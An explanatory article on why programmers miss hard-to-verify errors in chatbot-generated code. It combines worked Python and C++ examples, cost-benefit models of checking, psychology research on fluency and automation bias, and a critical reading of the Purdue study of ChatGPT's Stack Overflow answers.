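# Why Programmers Miss Errors in Fluent Chatbot Answers: Obvious and Hard-to-Verify Mistakes in Generated Code

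## Which coding errors are easy to see and which are hard

Many programmers now ask chatbots questions they would once have taken to a manual or a web forum. The reply is usually clear, confident prose with code attached. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of developers used or planned to use AI tools, but more distrusted the output (46%) than trusted it (33%). *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites those figures, reviews 126 studies of mistakes in AI-generated code, and finds that such mistakes are widespread.

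Distrusting a chatbot's answer helps only if it leads to a check that can find the mistake. Researchers at Purdue University reported in 2023 that programmers caught the obvious errors in ChatGPT's answers but often missed those they could find only by running the code or reading documentation. *Error visibility* refers to how much effort, and which check, it takes to expose an error.

### The parts of an answer and the ways to check it

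Code is a list of instructions in a programming language such as Python. When someone runs it, the computer carries out the instructions on some data, the input, and produces a result, the output. A function is a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result. For example, `round(3.5)` applies the function `round` to the number 3.5. Programmers usually borrow some functions from libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. The set of functions a library offers is its API (application programming interface).

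The computer acts only on the code in a chatbot's answer. The answer also includes a prose explanation, and the code usually contains comments, which are short notes for human readers that begin with a hash sign in Python. The Python documentation says comments are "ignored by the syntax", so a false comment never causes an error message. Explanations and comments both tend to make claims about libraries, such as that a certain function exists or that it handles an awkward case in a certain way. The code can be correct even when the explanation of why it works is false, or it can fail to do what a correct explanation describes.

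The most direct check is to run the code and look at the output. A unit test is more systematic. It runs one small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A single check of this kind is called a "test case" in Python's *unittest* documentation. A test covers only the input that its author thought of, and the author can also get the expected answer wrong. According to Gao and colleagues, Koohestani and colleagues criticized HumanEval, a set of Python problems that researchers often use to score code-writing models, for incorrect test cases and too little coverage.

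Documentation describes what a language or library does, and is normally written by the people who maintain it. A specification describes what a particular program should do. Most programmers work in an IDE (integrated development environment), a program for writing, running and debugging code (finding and fixing its faults). Many IDEs also check the code as the programmer types and underline possible errors.

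### Five levels of error visibility

Coding errors fall into a rough order based on how much time, effort and interruption is required by the easiest check that reliably exposes them.

1. Reading the answer
2. Compiling or running the code
3. Testing it with the right input
4. Consulting documentation or the specification
5. Use by other people, or by an attacker

Suppose someone asks for the highest price in a list and the code calls `min(prices)`, which returns the lowest. Anyone who knows a little Python can catch this error by reading the code, and perhaps some people who know none can too.

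A missing colon is hard to see, but Python detects it at once. The *Errors and Exceptions* page of the Python documentation gives the example `while True print('Hello world')`, which lacks a colon after `True`. Python will not start the program; it prints "SyntaxError: invalid syntax" and repeats the line with an arrow where it detected the error. According to the documentation, that is not always the place that needs fixing, but the programmer at least knows that something is wrong. Other errors appear only when the program reaches the faulty line. Python lists have no function called `average`, so if `prices` is a list, a program that contains `prices.average()` starts normally and then stops with an error message at that line. If that line runs only once a year, an ordinary trial run will miss the error. In languages such as Java, a compiler translates the whole program before it runs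 and rejects any call to a function that does not exist.

Most errors beyond this point are silent, meaning that the code runs without any message but gives a wrong or unsafe result. Suppose a program uses Python's `zip()` function to pair a list of pupils with a list of scores. With three pupils and three scores, it works. With three pupils and two scores, `zip()` stops at the end of the shorter list, and the third pupil is left out of the results. If the missing score was the first pupil's, the first pupil also receives the second pupil's score, and the second receives the third's. The Python documentation's *Built-in functions* page warns that such a mismatch may surface as "a hard-to-find bug in another part of the program" and recommends the option `strict=True`, which produces an error message when the lengths differ. Without that option, the programmer has to think of testing lists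 of unequal length to expose the error.

Some errors are hard to see because the reader doesn't know the right answer. According to the Python documentation, `round()` takes a number exactly halfway between two candidates to the even one, so 1.5 and 2.5 both become 2. Amos, in *How to Round Numbers in Python*, explains that always rounding halves in one direction would bias a large set of data, and that rounding to even reduces the bias. A chatbot might say instead that `round()` rounds halves up, as most people learn to do at school. A careful reader who tries `round(3.5)` gets 4 and takes the claim as confirmed, because every second number in the series 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 agrees with the false rule.

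A tutorial written before Python 3.0 could make the same claim and be right. Until that release, which van Rossum dates to December 3, 2008, in *What's New In Python 3.0*, Python rounded exact halves away from zero, which for positive numbers means up. The contributor xtreak (2019) quoted the release note about the change on Python's bug tracker, in reply to a user's report about rounding.

A short test would also expose this error if the person running it already suspected the even-number rule and therefore tried 2.5. Someone without that suspicion has a 50% chance of picking a half that agrees with the claim. A surprising result also needs interpreting. `round(2.675, 2)`, which asks for two decimal places, gives 2.67 where most people expect 2.68, because the computer cannot store most decimal fractions exactly, not because of the even-number rule. The documentation explains both cases.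 When the doubt is about what the program is supposed to do, the programmer needs to check the specification. Code that subtracts a discount after adding a delivery charge may do its arithmetic perfectly, but only the shop's written terms can show whether the discount was meant to apply to delivery.

The last group of errors passes all the checks a programmer would normally make. Suppose a web shop looks up orders by inserting whatever the customer types into a database command. The programmer tries a dozen names, and each brings up the right order. But if an attacker types a fragment of database language instead of a name, the database runs it as part of the command and may return every customer's record. Programmers call this an SQL injection, after the language used for such commands. Gao and colleagues list data leaks, unauthorized access and interruptions of service among the consequences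 of security weaknesses in generated code. Honest users can also expose errors in this group, because code that responds instantly for the programmer may become unusably slow when thousands of people use it at once.

### A worked example

The task is to find the most frequent two-letter sequence in a string (a piece of text), breaking ties alphabetically. It comes from an experiment in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), where one of the AI-generated suggestions included a false comment much like the one below.

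```python
def most_frequent_pair(text):
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    # Return the most frequent pair, resolving ties alphabetically
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
```

The function goes through the text one letter at a time, pairs each letter with its neighbour, and counts how often each pair occurs. It stores the totals in `counts`, a Python dictionary, which holds values under labels. Here the labels are the pairs. The last line picks the pair with the highest total.

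A reader sees tidy code with sensible names. The last line contains the words `max` and `counts`, and it does find a pair with the highest count. The reader takes the rest from the comment directly above it. A suspicious reader may notice that nothing in the line has to do with the alphabet, but must know two rules to be sure that the code is wrong and in which cases. When several items are equally large, `max()` returns the first one it meets, according to the Python documentation. And a dictionary keeps its entries in the order in which the program added them, even when their values change later; contributors to the forum thread *No explicit mention that dicts are ordered, and preserve insertion order* quote the documentation on this and trace the guarantee to version 3.7. A tie therefore goes to whichever pair appears earliest in the text.

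What a run reveals depends on the input.

| Input | Pairs and their counts | Correct answer | Result of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaab | aa 2, ab 1 | aa | aa |
| banana | ba 1, an 2, na 2 | an | an |
| tatagag | ta 2, at 1, ag 2, ga 1 | ag | ta |

Running the function once on "aaab" shows that it starts, counts properly and returns the right pair, but doesn't test ties, because the string has none. A test on "banana" is more misleading. The word has a tie between "an" and "na", so a programmer who chose it to test ties would see the correct answer and conclude that the comment was true. The answer is correct only by luck, because "an" happens to come first both in the alphabet and in the word. In a string of random letters with a two-way tie, the pair that comes first in the alphabet is equally likely to appear first or second in the string, so the code gives the correct answer half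 the time.

To expose the error, a test needs a tie in which the alphabetically later pair appears first. In "tatagag", for example, "ta" and "ag" both occur twice, so the correct answer is "ag", but the code returns "ta". No error message appears, so the programmer must have worked out the expected answer beforehand, or must at least look at "ta" and ask whether another pair is as frequent. Printing the tally along with the result makes that second check much easier, because the tally shows two pairs with a count of 2.

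Adding `sorted` fixes the error. `max(sorted(counts), key=counts.get)` goes through the pairs in alphabetical order, so when several pairs tie for the highest count, it correctly returns the alphabetically first one.

The same function has another fault that is easier to notice. A one-letter string contains no pairs, so the tally stays empty and `max()` stops the program with an error message. This fault also appears only with a particular input, but the user will know that something has failed, which isn't the case when the function returns "ta" for "tatagag".

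### Why the level of an error is not fixed

An experienced Python programmer who knows how `max()` handles equal values can spot the tie error in a few seconds of reading. A beginner may not be able to find it even with the documentation open, because nothing suggests which page to check. Similarly, the `round()` claim is obviously false to anyone who has once had a wrong total because of it.

Tools can also make errors easier to see. An IDE can underline a missing colon before anyone runs the program. Static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, can flag many pasted-together database commands before an attacker finds them. Researchers who study bugs don't rely on reading alone either. Of the studies in the review by Gao and colleagues that named their method, 39% ran the code, 35% used static analysis and 28% had people inspect it by hand.

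Gao and colleagues also summarize an online survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who work with language models. Most respondents found the bugs in generated code easy to identify, particularly in an IDE that checks code as they type, and they rated syntax errors the easiest to fix. They had difficulty diagnosing misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions, and omitted edge cases (unusual inputs such as a tie or an empty list). These answers fit the order of the levels well. But people can only report bugs they eventually noticed, so the survey probably makes errors look easier to find than they are.

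How hard an error is to notice does not determine how much damage it does. If `round()` only turns an average rating of 2.5 into a row of stars, believing the false rule about it does no harm, but in an invoicing system the same belief could put totals out by a cent many times a day. Some errors that are easy to notice do serious damage. For example, a program meant to add one line to a file of customer records might open the file in mode `'w'`, which empties an existing file before writing to it, instead of `'a'`, which adds to the end. The mistake is obvious after the first run, but that run has already erased the records.

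## Why people check some answers and not others

A programmer has to decide whether to check a chatbot's answer before knowing whether it contains an error or how much damage the error would do. Few people check everything. Ferdowsi and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies of programmers who use AI assistants, report that people use a method of checking less often when it takes more time. Programmers run generated code less often than they skim it, because running it takes longer and interrupts their work.

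That pattern suggests people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Psychologists have also found influences that have little to do with effort, such as how easy a statement is to read and how busy the reader is. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different advice for helping people catch more errors.

### Checking as a trade-off

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) draws on behavioral economics to explain *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. A person can accept the system's suggestion with almost no effort, or work harder to verify it or solve the problem alone. In this account, people choose whichever option seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, often without noticing that they are weighing anything. Overreliance is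 then a side effect of saving effort, and it should become rarer when checking is easier or a right answer is worth more.

A simple formula shows how such a choice might work. It is an illustration, and nobody needs to calculate it for the idea to hold. Suppose a person checks an answer when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the answer contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the time and effort the check takes. The left-hand side is the average gain from checking.

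Suppose an undetected error would take an hour to repair later (L = 60 minutes) and the programmer thinks one answer in five is wrong (p = 0.2). Running the code takes one minute and finds half of all errors, so it saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes, six times as long as it takes. Reading the documentation takes ten minutes and finds 80% of errors, so it saves an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 60 = 9.6 minutes. That is slightly less than the time it takes, so the programmer skips it even though it finds more errors.

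Now suppose that fluent prose convinces the same programmer that only one answer in twenty is wrong.

| Check | Cost | Chance of finding an error | Value if p = 0.2 | Value if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 1 minute | 0.5 | 6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Reading the documentation | 10 minutes | 0.8 | 9.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

Running the code is still barely worthwhile, but reading the documentation is now far from it. With these numbers, reading the documentation is worthwhile only if the programmer thinks the chance of an error is above about 21%, while running the code is worthwhile above about 3%. Anyone whose estimate falls between those figures will run the code but not read the documentation, and will miss errors that only the documentation would reveal.

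The amount of time an error would waste matters as much as its probability. If the code is going into an invoicing system where an error would waste ten hours, reading the documentation would save an average of 96 minutes at p = 0.2 and 24 minutes at p = 0.05, so the programmer should read it in both cases.

### How little a clean run proves

Code that runs without trouble can still be wrong, though a programmer may feel that the matter is settled. The chance that an error remains depends on how many errors a run can expose. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and running the code exposes half of the wrong ones. The other 90 answers pass, and 10 of them are wrong, so the chance of an error in an answer that passes is about 11%, down from 20%.

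But if most of the errors are silent, a run may find only one in ten. It then exposes 2 of the 20 wrong answers, and 18 of the 98 that pass are still wrong. The chance of an error has barely moved, from 20% to 18%. In general, the remaining chance is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator is the share of all answers that are wrong but pass the check, and the denominator is the share of all answers that pass. The formula assumes that the check never rejects a correct answer.

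A programmer who overestimates how many errors running the code will reveal will also undervalue the next check. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an error that would waste 90 minutes. Running the code reveals one such error in ten, but the programmer believes it reveals half. After a clean run, the programmer puts the remaining risk at 11%. If checking the documentation finds 80% of the remaining errors, the programmer would expect it to save 8 minutes on average, less than the ten minutes it takes. The true risk is 18%, so the check would save about 13 minutes on average, and the programmer is wrong to skip it.

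### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot tests. Practice rounds with feedback let participants see that the system made mistakes. In some conditions, the system also drew its route on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

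The first experiment varied the size of the maze. When participants saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in small ones (10 by 10). Showing the route as well made no notable difference in the small mazes, which people could easily solve, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50), which were hard to solve alone. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too, but did not find one.

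The second experiment replaced the drawn route with written directions such as "left, up, right". People accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions than with the line, and further analysis found no difference between the directions and no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions, although each saw only about three.

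In the fourth experiment, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. The fifth experiment measured how much pay people would give up for an easier version of the task. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the drawn route than for the written directions, a difference of roughly two cents.

These results are good evidence that people adjust how much they check according to the effort it takes and the reward for doing it. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because the stakes were low and the explanations always described the route accurately. A false comment claiming that code resolves ties alphabetically has no visible flaw comparable to a route that crosses a wall. The written directions, which most resemble a chatbot's prose, did not help people catch errors. But they did not make people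 more likely to accept wrong answers either, which is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes a wrong answer more believable.

### When skipping a check makes sense

In the example with p = 0.2 and L = 60, the programmer was right to skip the documentation. Reading it for 100 such answers would take 1,000 minutes and save 960 by exposing 16 errors. Someone who counted only missed errors might call the programmer careless for leaving those 16 in place.

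A missed error does not prove poor judgment. To show that someone should have checked, a researcher would have to know what that person had reason to believe, how long the check would have taken and what was at stake. Participants in an experiment may lose little or nothing by being wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the results of paid online studies may depend on whether people earn a bonus for correct answers.

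This defence has two weaknesses. Skipping a check is sensible only if the programmer's estimates of p and d are roughly right, and those estimates may come from impressions that have little to do with the code. The programmer may also count only their own losses, and so skip a check that could be well worth doing for other people's sake. In the web shop that is open to SQL injection, the programmer might spend a day on repairs after an attack, while the customers lose control of their personal data.

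### Easy reading and belief

*Processing fluency*, the ease with which people take in information, can create misleading impressions. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile," half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones, and asked whether they were true. The statements appeared on a white background in colors that were easy to read (blue or red) or harder to read (green, yellow or light blue). Participants called the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder-to-read ones true about as often as chance.

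Readers tend to judge a statement about geography as truer when the color of the text makes it easier to read, even though the color has no bearing on the facts. The usual explanation is that they take ease of reading as a sign of truth. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, and repeating a statement has a considerably larger one. *Processing of veracity cues*, a later paper on how people remember and judge information, notes that research on visual fluency is still scarce compared with research on repetition.

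If ease makes people more likely to believe something, difficulty might make them more likely to doubt it. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) ran four experiments in which people were given material in hard-to-read type or furrowed their brows while they worked. These people relied less on mental shortcuts and on superficial features of a persuasive message, and they did better on logic problems. The researchers suggest that a feeling of difficulty alerts people to think more carefully.

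Other psychologists dispute how this works. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, a reply to Alter and his co-authors, argues that the ease of reading a problem and the ease with which an answer comes to mind affect reasoning differently. A chatbot's answer is easy to read and also saves the reader from having to think of one, so it isn't obvious which finding applies.

Studies of colors and fonts provide evidence about clear presentation, but they apply to confident tone only by analogy. A warning such as "This may fail on ties" is as easy to read as a reassurance such as "This handles ties". Clear prose can also help readers catch errors, since a reader who understands what the code is meant to do has a better chance of noticing that it does something else.

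### Confidence in one's own checking

People who program with a chatbot spend less time writing code and more time evaluating code they did not write. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, argue that this demands a lot of *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. The programmer has to judge both the code and whether they would notice an error in it.

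Tankelevitch and colleagues distinguish two ways in which confidence can be accurate. *Calibration* is how closely someone's overall confidence matches how often they are right. *Resolution* is how much more confident they are in their correct judgments than in their incorrect ones. A programmer who feels 70% sure about every answer, and is right about 70% of them, has perfect calibration but no resolution, so their confidence can't help them decide which answers to check.

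Speed can raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In experiments that Tankelevitch and colleagues review, people rated the answer to a problem as more correct when it appeared sooner after the problem, and a faster web search made people more confident that they would remember what they found. A chatbot that produces a page of code in seconds might similarly raise readers' confidence in the code and in their ability to evaluate it. Confident people tend to spend less time thinking and change their minds less often.

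Length may also discourage checking. Ackerman, a psychologist whose work Tankelevitch and colleagues discuss, found that when reasoning problems took longer, people settled for answers they were less sure of, even when they could reply "I don't know". A programmer halfway through a long generated function might lower their standards in the same way.

Most of this is extrapolation. Tankelevitch and colleagues found no research that measured and manipulated users' self-confidence while they worked with generative AI. The closest studies used other kinds of AI system. In one study of chess players, confidence in their own ability predicted how much they relied on the system's advice, but confidence in the system did not.

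A more recent survey, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), found a similar disconnect among people who program. It analyzed 527 researchers' descriptions of a task they had done with an AI tool. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation of the output was not reliably related to the kinds of check they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. Each description covers one remembered task and may leave out checks, but the descriptions provide no evidence that confidence came from checking well.

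In the formula, this kind of overconfidence means overestimating d for reading, the check that takes the least effort. Suppose a programmer believes that reading exposes 80% of errors when it really exposes 20%. After reading an answer and finding nothing wrong, the programmer will think the chance of an error has fallen from 20% to about 5%, when it is still about 17%. Overconfidence in reading can therefore discourage further checks as much as the fluent prose did in the earlier example.

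### Attention and past reliability

Research on automation started long before chatbots, with systems such as those in aircraft cockpits. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related problems. *Complacency* means monitoring an automated system too little, and it occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention. *Automation bias* means relying on an imperfect decision aid instead of one's own checks. It leads people to miss problems that the aid does not flag and to follow its wrong advice. For example, a programmer may assume that code is fine because the IDE has underlined nothing, or may paste in a chatbot's faulty function.

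Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. They say attention is central to both. A programmer who is busy with a larger problem may never ask whether an answer needs checking.

People check a system less closely when it has usually been right. Up to a point this is reasonable, because past accuracy is evidence about the next answer. But silent errors make the record look better than it is. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong and running the code exposes only 2 of them, a programmer who relies on those runs will remember 98 successes and may conclude that p is 0.02 when it is actually 0.2. By the earlier arithmetic, even a one-minute run then seems worth only 0.6 minutes, so the programmer has reason to stop running the code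 too.

It is unclear how far the older research applies to chatbots. Someone monitoring an automated system may have nothing to do for long periods, whereas a programmer has asked for the answer and must use it. That gives the programmer more chances to notice a mistake, but it also means they are usually in the middle of something else.

### Where the predictions differ

Suppose an IDE automatically ran generated code and showed the results. If programmers skip checks because they take effort, they should now catch more errors. If the chatbot's prose has already convinced them, the results may make little difference, because they have no reason to look closely. And if their attention is elsewhere, they may just glance at the results and trust them.

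Changing the wording of answers is another way to test the two theories against each other. If fluent, assured writing makes wrong answers believable, then plainer or more hedged writing should lead to more checking. If people instead weigh the effort of checking against the chance of an error, wording should matter only when it indicates how likely an error is. They should soon ignore a warning like "this may contain mistakes" if it appears on every answer, because it doesn't help them choose which ones to check. Hedges that appear only on doubtful answers should help under either theory, so an experiment on the effect of tone itself has to vary the tone of right and wrong answers alike.

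All the theories allow for people checking less after a long run of correct answers, but they differ on what would make people check more again. If people skip checks that don't seem worth the effort, higher stakes should bring them back to checking, as the larger bonus did in the maze experiment. If the problem is divided attention, a reminder to be careful will probably achieve little, and people should miss more errors the busier they are. The maze results do not settle whether divided attention is the problem, because the participants had only one thing to do.

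## The Purdue study of ChatGPT's programming answers

The contrast between obvious errors and hard-to-verify ones comes from a study of ChatGPT's answers to programmers' questions on Stack Overflow. *Who Answers It Better?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) appeared as a preprint in August 2023, before peer review, and a revised version (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) appeared at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The researchers audited 517 of ChatGPT's answers, compared the wording of another 2,000 with that of human answers, and asked 12 programmers to judge both ChatGPT and human answers. The claim that programmers miss errors is based only on those 12 programmers.

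### The audit

The researchers took their questions from a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow's data and used only questions with an accepted answer, one the asker had marked as the solution. They balanced the sample between popular and rarely viewed questions, and between questions posted before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Two of the researchers then pasted each question into the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5.

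The researchers labeled the replies sentence by sentence, comparing them with the accepted answer and with documentation, tutorials and blog posts. An answer counted as correct only if no sentence in it contained an error, and 52% of the answers were incorrect. (The preprint's counts, 248 correct and 259 incorrect, add up to 507, so the second number is probably a misprint for 269.) Because working code with one false sentence in its explanation counted as an incorrect answer, the 52% is not the share of answers whose code failed.

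| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 54% | Explaining the benefits of a technique to someone who asked how to use it |
| Factual | 36% | Claiming that an API solves a problem when it does not |
| Code | 28% | Code that does not work or gives the wrong output |
| Terminology | 12% | Labeling Python code as Perl, another language |

The shares for each kind of error overlap because one answer can contain several kinds. They must be shares of the incorrect answers, since only 52% of all answers had any error, and 54% could not have had a conceptual one. On that reading, roughly one answer in seven contained faulty code. In most of the incorrect answers, the researchers found errors only in the prose, where a compiler cannot detect them.

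Of the code errors, 48% were wrong logic, 39% were wrong use of an API, library or function, and 11% were incomplete code. Only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer always rejects. Wrong logic usually produces a silent error, and wrong use of an API sometimes does. The audit did not record which errors were silent, so it gives only a rough idea of how visible the errors were.

In the discussion section of the 2024 version, Kabir and colleagues write that 98% of ChatGPT's code examples had correct syntax and 48% contained incorrect logic, but in the preprint's results, those are percentages of the code errors. The preprint's reading is safer, since it would be hard for about half of all code examples to have faulty logic when only 28% of the incorrect answers had a code error.

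Two people can disagree about whether an explanation is wrong or merely incomplete. When two of the researchers first labeled the same 20 answers separately, their agreement was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They revised their definitions until it reached 0.83, then divided the remaining answers between them. Most answers were therefore judged by only one researcher, who knew that ChatGPT had written them. The researchers used the accepted human answers as a reference and did not audit them in the same way, so the study does not measure how often human answers on Stack Overflow are wrong.

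ChatGPT's answers were more often incorrect for rarely viewed questions (58%) than for popular ones (45%), and for questions posted after its release (58%) than for older ones (47%). The researchers attribute these differences to the larger amount of material on popular and older topics in the model's training data. A programmer with a new or unusual question therefore has more reason to check the answer, but probably has fewer tutorials and forum threads to check it against.

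These error rates are for a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so rates for later models have to come from newer audits.

### A wrong answer from the audit

Kabir and colleagues reprint one incorrect answer in full. A beginner had written a C++ program that stores numbers in a list with ten places, numbered 0 to 9. The program asks for a place `i` and a value `v`, and it is supposed to stop if the place does not exist. Instead it kept crashing. Shortened, the relevant part looks like this:

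```cpp
if (i >= 0 || i < 10) {
    myData[i] = v;
}
if (i < 0 || i >= 10) {
    cout << "Index out of range. Exit.";
    return 0;
}
```

In C++, `||` means "or" and `&&` means "and". Every number is at least 0 or less than 10, so the first condition is always true. If the user types 25, the program tries to store a value in a place that does not exist and can crash before it reaches the lines meant to stop it. The human answer on Stack Overflow pointed this out and replaced `||` with `&&` in the first condition.

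ChatGPT attributed the crash to the second condition and made the same replacement there. The program would then stop only if `i` was both less than 0 and at least 10, which "is not possible" according to the final sentence of ChatGPT's own answer. The advice leaves the cause of the crash in place and disables the lines that should end the program.

Anyone who reads that final sentence closely can catch the error without running anything. A reader in a hurry may miss it, because the answer correctly suspects a confusion between "or" and "and" and proposes the right replacement, and only the line is wrong. Trying the corrected program with place 3 would not reveal the error, because the program would store the value and ask for the next one, as it should. A reader who skims the explanation would have to test a number outside the range to find the error.

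### How the answers sounded

To compare wording, the researchers collected ChatGPT's answers to 2,000 further questions and set each beside the accepted human answer. They used LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words belonging to categories such as negative emotion. For each category they calculated

(ChatGPT's average − human average) / human average

The table lists the results from the 2024 version that relate most directly to tone. A result of +20% means ChatGPT's average was a fifth higher.

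| Category | Difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical thinking | +20.7% | Yes |
| "Clout" (powerful, confident or influential expression) | +13.0% | Yes |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | −10.2% | Yes |
| Certainty words, such as "always" | −4.2% | No |
| Words about risk | −7.1% | No |
| Negative emotion | −34.5% | Yes |
| Informal language | −54.0% | Yes |

ChatGPT's answers were more formal and analytical than the human ones and expressed much less negative emotion. They scored higher on clout, a measure of how authoritative writing sounds, and hedged less with phrases like "perhaps" and "I guess". But if anything, they used slightly fewer words like "always". Their assured tone therefore came more from an authoritative manner and less hedging than from explicit claims of certainty, although the researchers did notice phrases such as "this will certainly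 fix it".

Kabir and colleagues also write that human answers warn of side effects more often than ChatGPT's do. The word counts support this only weakly, because the difference in risk words was not significant. Counting words can also miss warnings such as "This fails on an empty list," which has no obvious risk word.

The researchers also labeled 77% of the 517 answers as not concise, most often because they repeated something from the question or from elsewhere in the answer. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 214 for the human answers. Irrelevant background appeared more often in answers with conceptual errors. It gives a reader checking the answer more text to get through before finding the sentence that matters.

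The researchers compared ChatGPT with people but did not compare its correct answers with its incorrect ones, so these findings don't show that wrong answers sounded more assured than right ones. A programmer would need that comparison to use tone as a warning sign.

### Twelve programmers and eight questions

For the user study, the researchers recruited seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one professional software engineer by word of mouth. Of these 12 participants, eight rated themselves proficient programmers and four had never used ChatGPT. They worked through up to eight questions from the audit, on C++, PHP, HTML/CSS, JavaScript and Python. The researchers randomly chose five questions that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and three that it had answered correctly.

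For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer one after the other, in random order and in the same format. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, comprehensiveness, conciseness and usefulness. Then they said which answer they preferred, which one they thought a machine had written, and which one was incorrect, if either was. The researchers encouraged them to search the web and read tutorials and documentation, but did not let them use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT.

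Each participant had 20 minutes for eight questions and did not have to finish them all. They rated 56 pairs of answers in total, a little under five each. That left about four minutes to read each question and its two answers, check the answers and fill in the ratings. Reading a long documentation page for one question would have used up much of the session.

Participants failed to identify 39.34% of the incorrect answers. This is the study's nearest equivalent to a *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers that people judge to be right. The two measures differ because a participant could also fail by choosing the human answer as the incorrect one.

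The two decimal places in 39.34% suggest more precision than the study supports. If five-eighths of the 56 pairs included a wrong ChatGPT answer, there were about 35 chances to miss an error, and participants missed about 14. Even if those were 35 independent judgments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 56%. They were not independent, because the same 12 people were judging the same five wrong answers. The percentages also do not match the 56 pairs exactly. No whole number out of 56 gives 39.34%, and neither version of the paper includes the counts, so it is unclear how the researchers calculated it.

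A rate of missed errors should be read alongside how often people reject correct answers, since a programmer who distrusts everything will miss no errors but waste a lot of time. Neither version of the paper reports how often participants rejected the three correct ChatGPT answers. Participants also rated their confidence in their judgments, but the researchers did not report whether greater confidence went with more accurate judgments, so the study does not show how well calibrated participants were.

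The setting probably made some errors easier to catch than they would be in ordinary work. Participants could compare ChatGPT's answer with a good answer to the same question on the same page, and a disagreement meant that at least one needed a second look. Four participants said they had made this comparison. Someone who asks a chatbot usually sees only one answer. But people at work can try the code in their own program, have more than four minutes to do it, and have a reason to care whether it works.

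### The 77% in proportion

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. (In the preprint's abstract, Kabir and colleagues mistakenly give the preference rate as 39.34%, which is the rate of missed errors.) The 77% figure does not necessarily mean that programmers are drawn to wrong answers.

The researchers chose the questions so that five of ChatGPT's eight answers (62.5%) were wrong. If participants had picked their favorites at random, about 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would also have been wrong. The actual figure was 77%, but participants preferred only about 20 ChatGPT answers in the whole study, so the difference amounts to roughly three answers and could easily be due to chance.

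Taken literally, the figures also imply that participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in about 43% of the pairs where it was wrong and only about 21% of the pairs where it was right. That would be strange, because even if fluent prose hides errors, errors should not make an answer more attractive. The order of the questions may help explain the gap. Everyone saw the questions in the same order and few people finished, so early questions received more ratings than late ones. If most of the wrong answers came early, more than 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers that participants saw would have been wrong, and the gap would shrink or disappear.

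In around 15 cases, a programmer preferred an incorrect ChatGPT answer to a correct human one. But as a group, the participants could tell that ChatGPT's answers were worse. They preferred the human answer 65.18% of the time, and on average they rated the human answers higher for correctness (4.41 against 3.21), conciseness (4.16 against 3.69) and usefulness (4.21 against 3.42). They rated the two about equally for comprehensiveness.

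Participants also correctly identified which answers were ChatGPT's 80.75% of the time, despite the matching format. They mentioned formal language, length, tidy structure and errors that no person would make. Their ratings may therefore reflect their opinion of ChatGPT as well as the answers.

Other people's accounts of the results tend to omit these qualifications. *Purdue Study* (2024), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's website, states that "about one-third of developers" still trusted ChatGPT's confident responses. The underlying figure is a share of preferences among 12 people. It doesn't measure how many developers trust ChatGPT, and most of the 12 may have preferred its answer on some questions and the human answer on others.

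### How much the participants checked

Participants did more than read the answers, which rules out the simplest explanation for why they missed errors. In the 2024 version, Kabir and colleagues report that all 12 participants used an IDE on their own computer to copy code or test part of a solution from at least one answer. Nine used an online service for running code, and six used the editors built into tutorial sites.

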